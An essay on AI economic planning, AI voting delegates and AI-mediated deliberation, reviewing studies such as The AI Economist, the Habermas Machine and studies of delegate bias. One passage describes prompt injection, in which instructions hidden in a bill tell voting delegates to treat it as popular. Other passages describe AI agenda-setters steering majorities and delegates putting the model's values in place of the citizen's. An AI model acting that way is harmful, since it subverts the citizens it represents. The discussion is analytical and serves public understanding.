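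λ > (N / K) × [1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1)]

N is the number of cafés, and K is the number headquarters can track. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more valuable extra effort becomes when headquarters runs the cafés together. α is the share of a manager's contribution that she could still produce without headquarters. With 100 cafés, an α of 0.2 and a headquarters that can track only 20 cafés, the condition is met if coordination makes extra effort about six times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters track all 100, about 1.2 times is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can also be better when the gain is smaller.

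The early evidence comes from retail. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies had a computer system that told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest US retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to centralize control further, though they acknowledge that local control keeps an advantage where signals travel too slowly or where rare situations leave little data.

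This is good evidence that software can move decisions to a head office. It is much weaker evidence for a planned economy, because Walmart buys from suppliers at market prices, competes with other shops and can go bankrupt. Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, doubts that a model of a firm supports conclusions about command economies. He adds that knowledge can also move from head offices to local owners. A franchise's head office has expertise in marketing and supply chains, and a restaurant owner who could get that expertise from an AI might no longer need the franchise. Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether many people have capable AI or only a few.

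Another reply is that AI would make the economy harder to plan. In Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok predicts that millions of AI agents will buy, sell and plan strategies against each other, so any one AI would have to predict the others. More computing power would then make the economy more complex as fast as it made the planner more capable. This argument is strong against a government that buys the same AI as everyone else, but it assumes that no AI gets far ahead of the rest, as a singleton would. A planner that had banned or absorbed its rivals would face a simpler economy, but only because it had removed other people's ability to make their own plans.

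The Cosmos Institute makes a deeper objection, that some of the knowledge a planner needs doesn't exist until someone acts. Sony's market research in 1979 found no demand for a portable tape player that couldn't record. Its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway, and people discovered that they wanted one. A larger survey wouldn't have found this demand, because the product helped create it.

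But a planner can experiment too. Morita overruled his own company's research, and a superintelligence could make similar guesses, test them in a few towns and drop the failures. For this to work, customers must be free to refuse the product. Somebody also has to stop funding ideas that don't sell. An entrepreneur stops when his money runs out, but a planner might keep going for years. It would also help if people could try ideas the planner had rejected, because the planner's guesses may all miss the same things.

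The Cosmos Institute's further claim that AI can never match the judgment of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong with a borrower seems too confident. Driving was once a standard example of a skill nobody could write down, and cars now drive themselves. The stronger point is that the manager learns about the borrower partly through their relationship, and people behave differently when they know that what they say goes into a central file.

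### Truthful reporting

A plan also depends on reports from people who may benefit from misreporting. A Soviet factory director who admitted that he could make more boots would get a higher target the next year, so he had good reason to hide spare capacity. Targets also distorted what factories produced. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014), on Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty*, notes that a manager judged on quantity does better to make ten million defective products than 9,999,999 excellent ones. The review still treats misallocation as the main Soviet problem, but planners who rely on false reports will misallocate resources even if their calculations are perfect.

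Shalizi writes that there is no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie to planners, though economists have found partial solutions. Martin Weitzman's *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (1976) analyses a bonus scheme that rewards honest forecasts. Suppose planners suggest a target of 80,000 pairs of boots to a factory director who knows he can make 100,000. He earns 2 roubles for every pair he promises above 80,000 and 1 rouble for every pair he makes beyond his promise, but loses 3 roubles for every pair he falls short.

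If the director promises 100,000 pairs and delivers them, he earns 40,000 roubles. If he promises only 80,000 and makes 100,000, he earns 20,000. If he promises 120,000 and makes 100,000, he gains 80,000 and loses 60,000, which again leaves 20,000. He therefore earns the most by promising what he can actually make. The scheme breaks down when the planners use this year's output as next year's suggested target, because making 100,000 pairs again would then earn him no bonus.

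Factory directors would find it harder to deceive a superintelligent planner, which could inspect the machines through sensors and compare each factory with thousands of others. The planner could also promise never to raise a factory's targets because its director had reported honestly, though this would help only if people had reason to believe the promise. If it ran the factories itself, it would have no directors to deceive it, but people would then depend on its own reports on the factories.

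The planner would still depend on what people say they want. If flats are free, everyone has a reason to exaggerate how urgently they need one. A price discourages this because people have to give up something else to pay it, but it also shuts out those who need a flat and have no money.

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no set of rules can guarantee every worthwhile sale between a buyer and a seller if both are free to walk away and there is no outside subsidy. The proof assumes that only the seller knows the least she would accept, only the buyer knows the most he would pay, and neither can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile. It applies to markets as much as to planners, however intelligent the person writing the rules is.

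The proof assumes that people's valuations are private. If a superintelligence could read the buyer's messages and predict what he would pay, it wouldn't need to ask him, and the proof would no longer apply. So greater intelligence reduces this obstacle partly through better rules and partly through surveillance, and citizens might reasonably accept the rules but refuse the surveillance.

### Experiments with AI planners and traders

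The best-known experiment with an AI planner is *The AI Economist*, published in 2020 by Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce. They built a small simulated world in which agents gathered and traded wood and stone, and used them to build houses for money. The agents had different skills and learned by trial and error to earn more for less effort. A separate AI learned to set their income tax rates over ten tax years in each run, with the goal of maximising equality multiplied by total output.

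By that measure, the AI's taxes did 16% better than a leading formula developed by the economist Emmanuel Saez, even though the agents learned to dodge taxes by alternating between years of high and low income. When people recruited online played a version of the game in place of the agents the AI had trained with, its taxes did only about as well as the Saez formula on the same measure. The simulation also had just four builders, so it was far simpler than a country's economy.

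*LLM Economist* (2025), by Seth Karten and colleagues, replaced these agents with up to 100 language models playing people with different backgrounds. Another language model set the taxes, and it too improved on Saez's solution. The result shows that a language model can search for a good tax schedule, but the simulated taxpayers may not react to a tax rise as real people would.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from a team at Microsoft, tested AI agents in a market where they shopped on behalf of customers and sold on behalf of businesses. The best models came close to the ideal outcome when they could easily find the right sellers, and did worse as the market grew. They also tended to take the first offer they received, so a business gained 10 to 30 times more from answering quickly than from offering better quality.

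In Anthropic's Project Vend, also in 2025, the company's Claude model ran a small shop in its office. It lost money, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let employees talk it into discounts. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think a future version could do much better, which is reasonable given how much more capable models have become since. The failures are therefore weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do. The experiments' designs are more informative, because in every case people had already decided what counted as success.

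### The choice of what to maximise

A firm can usually plan for profit. It can use market prices to work out how many extra towels it must sell to make up for one fewer sheet. This helps explain why so much planning already happens inside companies. A whole economy has no equivalent target. Profit is a claim on goods that other people produce, and Shalizi points out that an economy cannot sensibly maximise its claims on itself.

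Kantorovich avoided the problem by assuming that someone had already fixed the proportions, say three towels for every sheet, and maximising output in those proportions. But someone still had to choose them, and a human dictator couldn't do it well, because nobody has real preferences about 12 billion quantities. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would then have to fill in the details, which would require value judgements, as defining "urgent need" did in the housing office.

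A superintelligence could remove much of this difficulty. It could learn what each person wants in far more detail than any ministry, and work out what a summary implies for every town. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by the Cosmos Institute, argues that AI could embody the preferences and knowledge of many or even all humans. But knowing everyone's preferences wouldn't determine how much weight each should get.

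A planner might have to choose between two plans for an economy of three households. The households would earn $20,000, $40,000 and $120,000 under the first plan, and $35,000, $45,000 and $70,000 under the second. A planner that maximises total income would choose the first, which gives $180,000 against $150,000. *The AI Economist* multiplied total income by an equality score that runs from 0, when one agent has everything, to 1, when all have the same. The first plan scores about 0.44 and the second about 0.77, so the products are about 80,000 and 115,000, and a planner using this measure would choose the second. Even a planner that forecast every income correctly could not choose between the plans until someone had decided which measure to use.

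The market isn't a neutral way to make the choice, because it responds to wants in proportion to the money behind them. A rich man buying a second home can outbid a poor family buying its first. Shalizi thinks full planning is unworkable, but he regards weighting wants by money as a choice of values, just as any planner's formula would be. He favours a more equal distribution of money so that markets respond to more people's needs.

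Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute propose that AI intermediaries bargain for large groups of consumers and pay suppliers according to how much they have benefited people, instead of for hours or subscriptions. The Cosmos Institute replies that someone would have to define benefit in terms a machine can assess, and that most people would never inspect the definition. Competition between intermediaries would help, but users would be choosing between definitions of what is good for them that they had no part in writing.

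A similar difficulty affects a possibility that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raises in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. If AI eventually makes human labour uneconomic, he writes, one possibility might be a capitalist economy of AI systems that give resources to people according to what the systems think "makes sense to reward in humans", a judgment derived ultimately from human values. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, lists the passage among areas where Amodei believes people would do best to step back. The essay is more tentative than that, since Amodei also mentions a large universal basic income as another option and warns that all the options have "tons of possible problems".

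Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei is "somewhat skeptical" that AI could solve the socialist calculation problem and says that governments should not hand over their economic policy even if it could. He suspects that an economy is like a chaotic system and that people have to manage it mostly in a decentralised way. He also reports Brynjolfsson's counterargument about Walmart and Uber. He is more hopeful about AI "finance ministers and central bankers" who would pull a few levers, as officials did in East Asian countries that grew by about 10% a year. On the earlier ladder of roles, these AIs could be advisers or office-holders, and a parliament could still set their goals.

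If AI systems decided what an economy rewards and based those decisions on human values, they would have to weigh conflicting views, such as that hard work deserves more, that need deserves more, and that everyone deserves the same. They would be administering a policy if voters could change how much each view counts. Otherwise, they would be making the policy themselves, even if they had studied voters' values with great care.

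Some of these choices have no answer that everyone affected could agree on. Every plan must set how much people consume now and how much they invest for later. In the 1930s Soviet planners built heavy industry by holding down consumption, and millions starved while the state took grain from the countryside. A superintelligence could find a far less cruel way to achieve growth and show citizens how much consumption they would give up at each rate of investment. But it could not determine the right rate from the data, because some of the people who consume less will die before they see the benefits, and some of those who benefit have not been born.

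## Could citizens direct it by voting in real time?

A superintelligence that plans an economy needs somebody to tell it how to weigh one household's income against another's, and in a democracy that would be the citizens. They now choose a government every few years and leave most decisions to it. Supporters of continuous electronic voting want citizens to decide policies themselves as questions come up. As early as 1940, the American designer Buckminster Fuller imagined a machine that would let every adult vote daily and in secret.

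The main obstacle is time. A city run by software might make a thousand decisions a day that some resident would want a say in, from the rent in a new block of flats to the route of a bus. At five minutes each, voting on all of them would take about 83 hours a day, and a resident with half an hour a day could vote on only six.

A city of a million adults could vote on 1,000 questions a day without any AI if a lottery assigned six questions to each adult. Each question would then have 6,000 voters, enough to measure opinion to within about 1.3 percentage points. If 51% of the city supported a plan, those voters would wrongly reject it about 6% of the time. Lotteries are a serious alternative to AI delegates, but at five minutes per question, this one would require half an hour a day from everyone, for life, and five minutes may not be enough to understand a zoning plan. Most proposals therefore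 let someone or something else vote on the citizen's behalf.

### Passing on the vote

Under liquid democracy, a citizen can vote on any question herself or pass her vote, topic by topic, to anyone she trusts, and take it back whenever she likes. The person who receives it can also pass it on. A tenant might give her housing votes to a neighbour who used to be a surveyor and her health votes to her sister, who is a nurse.

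Germany's Pirate Party used software of this kind, called LiquidFeedback, from 2010. In *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, Christoph Kling and colleagues (2015) found that a few "super-voters" collected enough votes to have great power in theory, though they often voted with the majority. Party members had given that power to people who had never stood for election. Even a retired delegate with plenty of free time could not read a thousand proposals a day.

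In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed that software agents vote on citizens' behalf, an idea he called augmented democracy. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes it as a middle way between electing representatives and voting on everything directly. Parties offer policies in bundles, so a voter who likes one party's housing policy and another's tax policy has to give one of them up. A personal software agent could vote on each policy separately. In *December's Reimagining Democracy Workshop* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier pictured a device in your pocket that votes in your name thousands of times a day. This differs from electing an AI politician because each agent answers to one person. Voters have shown limited interest in AI politicians. An "AI Mayor" candidate in Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, for example, won 4,013 votes in 2018 and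 516 in 2022.

In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander described a more ambitious version, a "Parliament of Angels", as one of several ways that AI might govern well. A citizen would train an AI on her politics by writing essays, answering a questionnaire, or naming a commentator she mostly agrees with and listing the exceptions. The AI would then vote as she would if she were smarter, better informed and willing to spend thousands of hours negotiating with everyone else's AIs. She could still override it. Alexander's AI would have far more discretion than Hidalgo's agent because it would try to improve on her opinions, not just copy them.

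### From an opinion to a payment

Suppose the AI that runs the city's housing budget proposes to spend $30 million on turning an empty office block into flats. Before the vote, each delegate has to learn its citizen's views from an interview, a survey or her past votes. It then predicts how she would vote and tells her, and she has until Friday to change the vote. The system adds up the votes, and the result authorises the payment or blocks it.

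The way delegates' votes are counted can also change the result. Suppose that 60% of residents are each 55% likely to support the plan, and the other 40% are each 10% likely to. If every delegate casts a whole vote for the side its resident is more likely to support, the plan wins with 60%. If the delegates instead report probabilities and the system averages them, support is 37% (33% plus 4%) and the plan loses. The average is the better estimate of how residents would vote themselves, but citizens may find it strange to cast 55% of a vote.

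Overriding a delegate is only useful if the citizen notices its mistakes. If it cast a thousand votes a day and each took five minutes to check, she could check only six in half an hour. The delegate could show her the votes it is least sure about, but this would miss the cases in which it is confident and wrong.

A citizen may also trust her agent too readily. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, helped 12 people in Britain design agents to express their preferences about household energy. Most thought the agents represented them well, and some felt the agents put their views better than they could themselves. But when the people and the agents separately answered the same new questions, their answers matched only some of the time. The agents were also more decisive than the people, and more like each other. The sample is tiny, but the result is worrying because these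 people had taken more trouble over their agents than most voters would.

The closest existing thing to the last step is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), an online group that keeps its money on a blockchain and whose members usually vote with digital tokens. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) describes how AI agents could watch for relevant proposals, vote on a member's behalf, and pay out the money automatically. This could help DAOs, since few of their members vote. But *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns that a few sophisticated agents could dominate the voting, and finds that no DAO limits the share of votes that AI agents may hold.

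Automatic payment stops officials from ignoring a vote they dislike, but it also removes the delay in which a court could stop an unlawful one. The European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution stating that AI should not lead to purely automated political decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. Under that principle, a person would have to take responsibility for each decision after the delegates had voted.

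### Why the direction of the errors matters

Suppose 510,000 of the city's million voters support the office conversion and 490,000 oppose it. Each delegate has a 10% chance of getting its citizen wrong, whichever side she is on. The system then correctly counts 459,000 supporters and mistakenly counts 49,000 opponents as supporters, which makes 508,000, or 50.8%, so the plan still passes. With so many voters, luck would typically move the total by only about 300 votes.

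Now suppose the delegates get every opponent right but misjudge 10% of the supporters, perhaps because the underlying model counts every homeowner as an opponent of new flats. The plan gets 459,000 votes, or 45.9%, and fails. Yet these delegates made only 51,000 mistakes, compared with 100,000 in the first case. They are 94.9% accurate and the others are 90% accurate, so a city that bought the more accurate system would get the wrong result.

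In general:

counted support = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

Here s is the true share of supporters, a is the share of supporters whom the delegates get wrong, and b is the share of opponents they get wrong. If a and b are equal and below one half, the margin shrinks but the majority still wins. If b is zero and true support is 51%, getting 2% of supporters wrong is enough to reverse the result.

Shared bias is therefore more dangerous than random error, and AI delegates are likely to share biases because millions of them may run on the same few models. A misleading campaign can also push many human voters in the same direction, but a single software update could shift every delegate that runs on the same model.

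A city could check for such a bias by asking 6,000 randomly chosen residents to vote for themselves and comparing their votes with those their delegates would have cast. With the 2% error among supporters, it would find about 61 mismatches, all in the same direction, which could hardly be chance. The check works less well for a Parliament of Angels. If a delegate is supposed to vote as a wiser version of the citizen, a mismatch might mean that the delegate is biased or that it is working as intended.

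### Experiments with AI delegates

During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers used a website to choose between pairs of policies. The 67 policies came from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers. The models then predicted the choices of the other half from facts such as age, education and political orientation. The best model was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models did better than a rule that assumed everyone always preferred their own side's policies.

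All six models were better at predicting liberals than conservatives, and graduates than non-graduates. Some also changed many of their answers when the researchers swapped the order of the two policies. These models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do, but the uneven accuracy has appeared again with newer models.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate particular people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and a language model then tried to answer survey questions as each person would. The first version of the study became known for its figure of 85%, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains is a ratio. The simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their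 own answers two weeks later.

In a 2026 revision, Claude Opus 5.5 matched 60.4% of people's answers when given only demographic facts, hardly better than the 59.3% baseline from giving everyone the most common answer. With the interview and a survey, it matched 72.8%. The people matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so the model had closed about two thirds of the gap between the baseline and people's own consistency.

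The simulations had almost no overall lean to the left or right. But their opinions varied less than the real people's and followed ideology more closely, with an average correlation of 0.38 instead of 0.26. A parliament of such delegates would be more partisan than the citizens it represented. Interviews also didn't help the model predict what people did in games played for real money, which is a reason to be cautious about letting such delegates vote on budgets.

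*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on shared bias. The researchers gave two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.1, short profiles of real Americans and asked how each person had voted in 2012, 2016 and 2020. For 2020, both models were right about 85% of the time, but Claude put men's support for the Democratic candidate 10.6 points too low and women's 3.5 points too high. Claude's predicted gender gap was about three times the real one in all three elections.

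Asking Claude again didn't help, since it gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. When it was told to represent racial groups fairly, its worst racial error roughly doubled in two of the elections. Leaving gender out of the profiles cut the largest gender error by 42%, but leaving out race made the racial errors worse. Across the whole electorate, Claude's error in 2020 was 3.1 points, enough to change the winner of a close race.

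The profiles in this study had only a few facts each. Park and colleagues found that richer information reduces distortion, so delegates built from more detailed profiles would do better. However, citizens who won't sit through a two-hour interview would get less accurate delegates. If their politics also differ from other citizens', the errors will favor one side.

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a study from Germany, found a large bias in voting advice. Google's model advised 29% of a sample of voters to choose the far-right AfD. An expert model recommended the party to 20% of them, and 15% said they had voted for it. Even if some people hid an AfD vote, that would not explain the gap between the two models' recommendations.

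An AI can agree with most vote outcomes without representing voters. *DAO-AI* (2025) reports that an AI voter agreed with the final outcome of DAO votes 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. A delegate that always backed the expected winner would score well, whatever the people it represented wanted.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI copies of a group's members can match the group's average behaviour while revealing little about which individuals differ from it. The average would stay the same even if the copies' answers were shuffled among the people. Only the total matters in a yes-or-no vote, but an ordinary poll can estimate that. An AI delegate that bargains for one tenant needs information about what that tenant wants.

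The experiments above mostly test how well a model copies opinions. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used 100 fictional voters to compare copying a person's opinions with judging their interests. When the models predicted how these voters would vote on increasing immigration to the United States, 59% were in favour. When the models judged what would be best for the same voters in the long term, support rose to 92%, close to the models' default view. Support for limiting carbon emissions also rose, from 75% to nearly 100%, and most experts would agree with the models on that policy.

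A citizen who wants a wiser delegate might welcome the second change and object to the first, but the same method produced both. This is the main weakness of the Parliament of Angels. A superintelligent delegate could know its citizen far better than these models did, and perhaps predict her votes almost perfectly. But it would still need a standard for what counts as her wiser opinion, and if every delegate got that standard from the same company, the company's values could determine every vote. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes AI representatives for shareholder votes, where it would be safer to test whether this happens.

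### Who sets the agenda?

A majority's preferences can go round in a circle, as the Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in 1785, and this can happen even if every delegate is perfectly accurate. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have to choose between building flats, subsidising rents and repairing old houses. Ana ranks them build, subsidise, repair. Ben ranks them subsidise, repair, build, and Chloe ranks them repair, build, subsidise. Building beats subsidies by two votes to one, because Ana and Chloe prefer it. Subsidies beat repairs by two to one, and repairs beat building by two to one.

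Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the winner by holding back their preferred option until the last vote. If the first vote is between building and subsidies, building wins and then loses to repairs. If the first vote is between subsidies and repairs, subsidies win and then lose to building. With continuous voting there might be no last vote, and the city could keep switching among the three options forever.

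Majority voting does not always produce cycles. If the question is how much to spend, and everyone prefers sums closer to their own ideal, the middle voter's choice beats every other. But if a large electorate ranked its options at random, no option would beat all the others about 9% of the time with three options and 49% of the time with ten. Real preferences are less random, though votes on who gets the money are especially likely to produce cycles.

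Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that no voting rule removes the problem entirely. He wanted a method that turns any set of individual rankings into a group ranking without cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must do the same. The group's choice between two options must also depend only on how people rank those two, not on what they think of a third. With three or more options, the only method that meets all these conditions is to copy a single voter's ranking, which makes that voter a dictator.

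Every democratic method of combining citizens' rankings breaks at least one of Arrow's conditions. Majority voting can produce cycles. Giving points for first, second and third place avoids them, but adding an unpopular option can then change which of the others wins. A superintelligence could not design a ranking method that meets every condition, but it could escape them by having delegates report how strongly citizens feel as well as how they rank the options. It would then face two of the economic planner's problems again, which are deciding how much weight to give each person's wants and stopping people from exaggerating them.

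The danger grows when the AI drafts the options as well as ordering them. Suppose three districts of equal size share the $200 million housing budget, and every resident votes for whichever option gives her own district more.

| Proposal | North | East | West | Majority in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $67m | $67m | $66m | |
| First | $90m | $110m | $0 | North and East |
| Second | $120m | $0 | $80m | North and West |
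| Third | $150m | $50m | $0 | North and East |
| Fourth | $180m | $0 | $20m | North and West |

After four fair votes, each with a two-thirds majority, North has 90% of the money. In *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1976), Richard McKelvey proved that when policies differ in more than one respect, someone who controls the agenda can usually lead a majority from any policy to any other through a series of votes. Human politicians rarely know enough about voters to do this, but a governing AI with access to everyone's delegates would.

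An AI that decides what citizens vote on can steer the result even by offering a single option. Suppose most residents want to spend $200 million on housing, dislike overspending as much as underspending, and know that the budget will fall to $100 million if they vote no. They will accept any budget between $100 million and $300 million. An AI whose goal is to build as many flats as possible can offer only $290 million and win. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal described this kind of power in 1978.

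Good delegates would offer some protection. East's delegates could see where the first proposal leads and refuse it, which few human voters would have time to do. They could also bargain with West's delegates for a lasting deal. Delegates only help if they are roughly as capable as the AI that sets the agenda and independent of it. If the same company's model sets the agenda and acts as the delegates, the governing AI is close to instructing itself.

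A city could also let residents add their own options and have the delegates compare every pair at once, so that the order of votes no longer matters. It would still need a rule for breaking cycles, and should choose one before anyone knows whom the rule will favour. Even then, with a thousand decisions a day, residents would depend on the AI to tell them which options exist.

### Secrecy and security

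The secret ballot protects a tenant whose landlord would punish her for voting the wrong way. Her delegate weakens that protection because it keeps a record of her views. Even *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (2023), a fairly hopeful paper about the technology, calls the privacy concerns "considerable". Someone who gets hold of her delegate can learn more than the single choice on a stolen ballot paper, because they can ask it what she thinks about anything, including questions that have never come to a vote.

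Estonia, which allows online voting in national elections, partly protects voters from coercion. Voters can change an online vote as often as they like, and a paper vote replaces it, so a bully who watches someone vote can't be sure that the vote will count. Cryptographers have also designed systems that give each voter a false password, which appears to work but casts votes that the system discards. A delegate could also have a false password, which would make it show invented opinions to someone coercing the voter, such as a landlord.

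Neither method stops the authorities from reading the delegates if the state runs them. Citizens would be safer running delegates on their own devices. The model in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) is somewhat encouraging because it runs on a laptop and predicts the direction of differences between groups about as well as leading commercial models do. But it simulates populations, which is easier than representing one person.

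Hackers could attack the voting system or the delegates. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) reports that printed return codes, public tests and outside audits increase trust in digital voting. Each voter gets a sheet of paper with a different return code for every answer, and checks it against the code the system shows for the vote it recorded. In 2019, researchers examining the published code of Switzerland's online voting system found a flaw that could have let an insider change votes undetected. Switzerland withdrew the system and resumed trials with a new one in 2023. Public testing caught the flaw, but a four-year wait for a repair would be too long for a state that votes a thousand times a day.

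A return code proves that the system recorded what the delegate sent, but not that the delegate sent what the citizen wanted. Attackers can change a language model's behaviour by hiding instructions in the text it reads, a technique called prompt injection. A lobbyist might bury a sentence on page 400 of a bill telling delegates to treat the bill as popular with their citizens. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks on AI systems that summarise a group's opinions and found that the attacks' success depended partly on how opinion was divided. Filters and special training can make models more resistant, but an attack that works on one delegate may work on every copy of it.

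The system must also make sure that each delegate belongs to a real person. The forum post *Can AI transform the electorate into a citizen's assembly* predicts that securing public digital systems will be a harder problem than the AI itself.

### Changing minds and permanent minorities

The people Park and colleagues interviewed changed about one answer in five within two weeks. Many of those changes would cancel out across a million voters. But a shocking crime or a false rumour moves many people in the same direction at once, and continuous voting would turn their reaction into law before they had time to reconsider. Long projects would also suffer. If support for the office conversion fell from 51% to 49% in its fifth month, work would stop and leave the city with a half-converted building.

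The city could slow this down by requiring a majority to last for three months before a policy takes effect, and by requiring 55% to cancel a project once work has begun. Elections have the same weakness, since they measure opinion on one day and fix the result for years. With sensible delays, continuous voting might produce steadier policy than elections do, but it would no longer strictly be real-time voting.

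Delays don't help people who are always outvoted. If a city has $200 million to spend on projects that cost $20 million each, and 60% of its residents live in the north and 40% in the south, the northern majority can choose all ten projects. A voting rule called the method of equal shares gives each resident an equal part of the budget to spend on projects she supports. The northerners could then pay for six projects and the southerners for four. The Swiss city of Aarau has used a method of this kind. Pournaras and colleagues describe evidence that fairer voting methods produce more winning projects, represent voters better and reduce the effect of biases in AI voting assistance.

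Dividing money fairly is easier than protecting rights. In 2009, 57.5% of Swiss voters approved a ban on new minarets, and no way of sharing a budget would have helped the country's Muslims. Perfectly accurate delegates would have approved the ban too, and faster. Protecting a minority then requires a court that can overrule the vote and a governing AI that obeys the court even when most delegates instruct it otherwise.

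## Can AI help citizens reach decisions of their own?

A more modest proposal than having AI delegates vote for citizens is to let citizens keep making decisions themselves, with AI helping them find policies they can all accept. Dario Amodei is among those who want AI to aid democratic decisions this way. Nobody has to guess how a citizen would vote, but the process is again limited by how much time citizens have. *Habermolt* (2026) tries to overcome this limit with AI representatives that deliberate for people, much as delegates would.

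### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which a Google DeepMind team tested in 2023. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure.

Suppose five residents are discussing the plan to turn the empty office block into flats. Each privately writes a paragraph giving her opinion and her reasons. A language model drafts 16 statements meant to express what the group has in common. A second, smaller model predicts how each resident would rank the drafts, and the system counts the predicted rankings like ballots in an election. It repeats this to produce a few winning drafts, which the residents then rank themselves. Each resident criticises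 the top statement, the system writes new versions based on the criticisms, and the residents rank those too. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In 75 groups, the researchers picked one member at random to compete with the machine as a mediator, gave that person some training, and promised a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%, a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length.

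Participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. The groups also became less divided, as the gap between the shares of members on each side of a question grew by about 8 percentage points on average. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority side widens that gap by 40 points, so the average effect was equivalent to one person switching in every fifth group. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge. But groups did converge in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

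The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as those of the majority. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

The team also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one did not hear from experts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the Habermas Machine does not inform participants. If all five residents think the office conversion will cost half its true price, it may write a wrong statement that they all endorse.

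### Later tests and criticism

The model behind the Habermas Machine was already old when the results came out. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election contributed most to the system's success. They add that designers could change how votes are counted to give minorities more weight. An earlier version tested a rule that considered only the most dissatisfied member. Whoever chooses the rule therefore has some control over which compromise the group sees.

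The most similar later experiment, also from Google DeepMind, was less encouraging. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to divide a real donation budget of $7,200 among charities. Each group chatted for five minutes at a time, usually with an AI facilitator. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but the groups already agreed so much that there was little room for improvement.

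Participants still preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone, but some members dominated the discussion as much as before. The facilitators also affected where the money went. One of them lowered the Global Fund for Women's share by 5.5 percentage points compared with groups without AI. The researchers suspect that the facilitators made unusual proposals seem more reasonable by repeating them.

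The facilitators in this study joined a live chat and did not collect private opinions or simulate an election, so it was not a replication and doesn't overturn the earlier result. It does show that participants' satisfaction is a poor test of a mediator. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), 37% of an AI mediator's messages contained affirming content, compared with 19% of human mediators' messages. People cared slightly more about the issues in dispute after talking to the AI, and less after talking to a human. Flattery may make a mediator popular but also make compromise harder.

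Other critics object to the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system designed to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's own idea of deliberation, in which people reason freely and need not agree. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic life. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never spoke to each other, so endorsing the same group statement may not have helped them understand one another. The team replies that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that agreed information is useful for later decisions. That reply is convincing for a housing budget, but less so for a dispute between communities that distrust each other.

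Using AI may discourage some citizens from taking part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI and expected it to be of lower quality. If those who distrust AI stay away, any agreement the others reach will not include their views.

### Polis and vTaiwan

Polis, an older online tool, looks for agreement among thousands of people without writing a compromise for them. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. They can't reply to each other, which prevents most quarrels.

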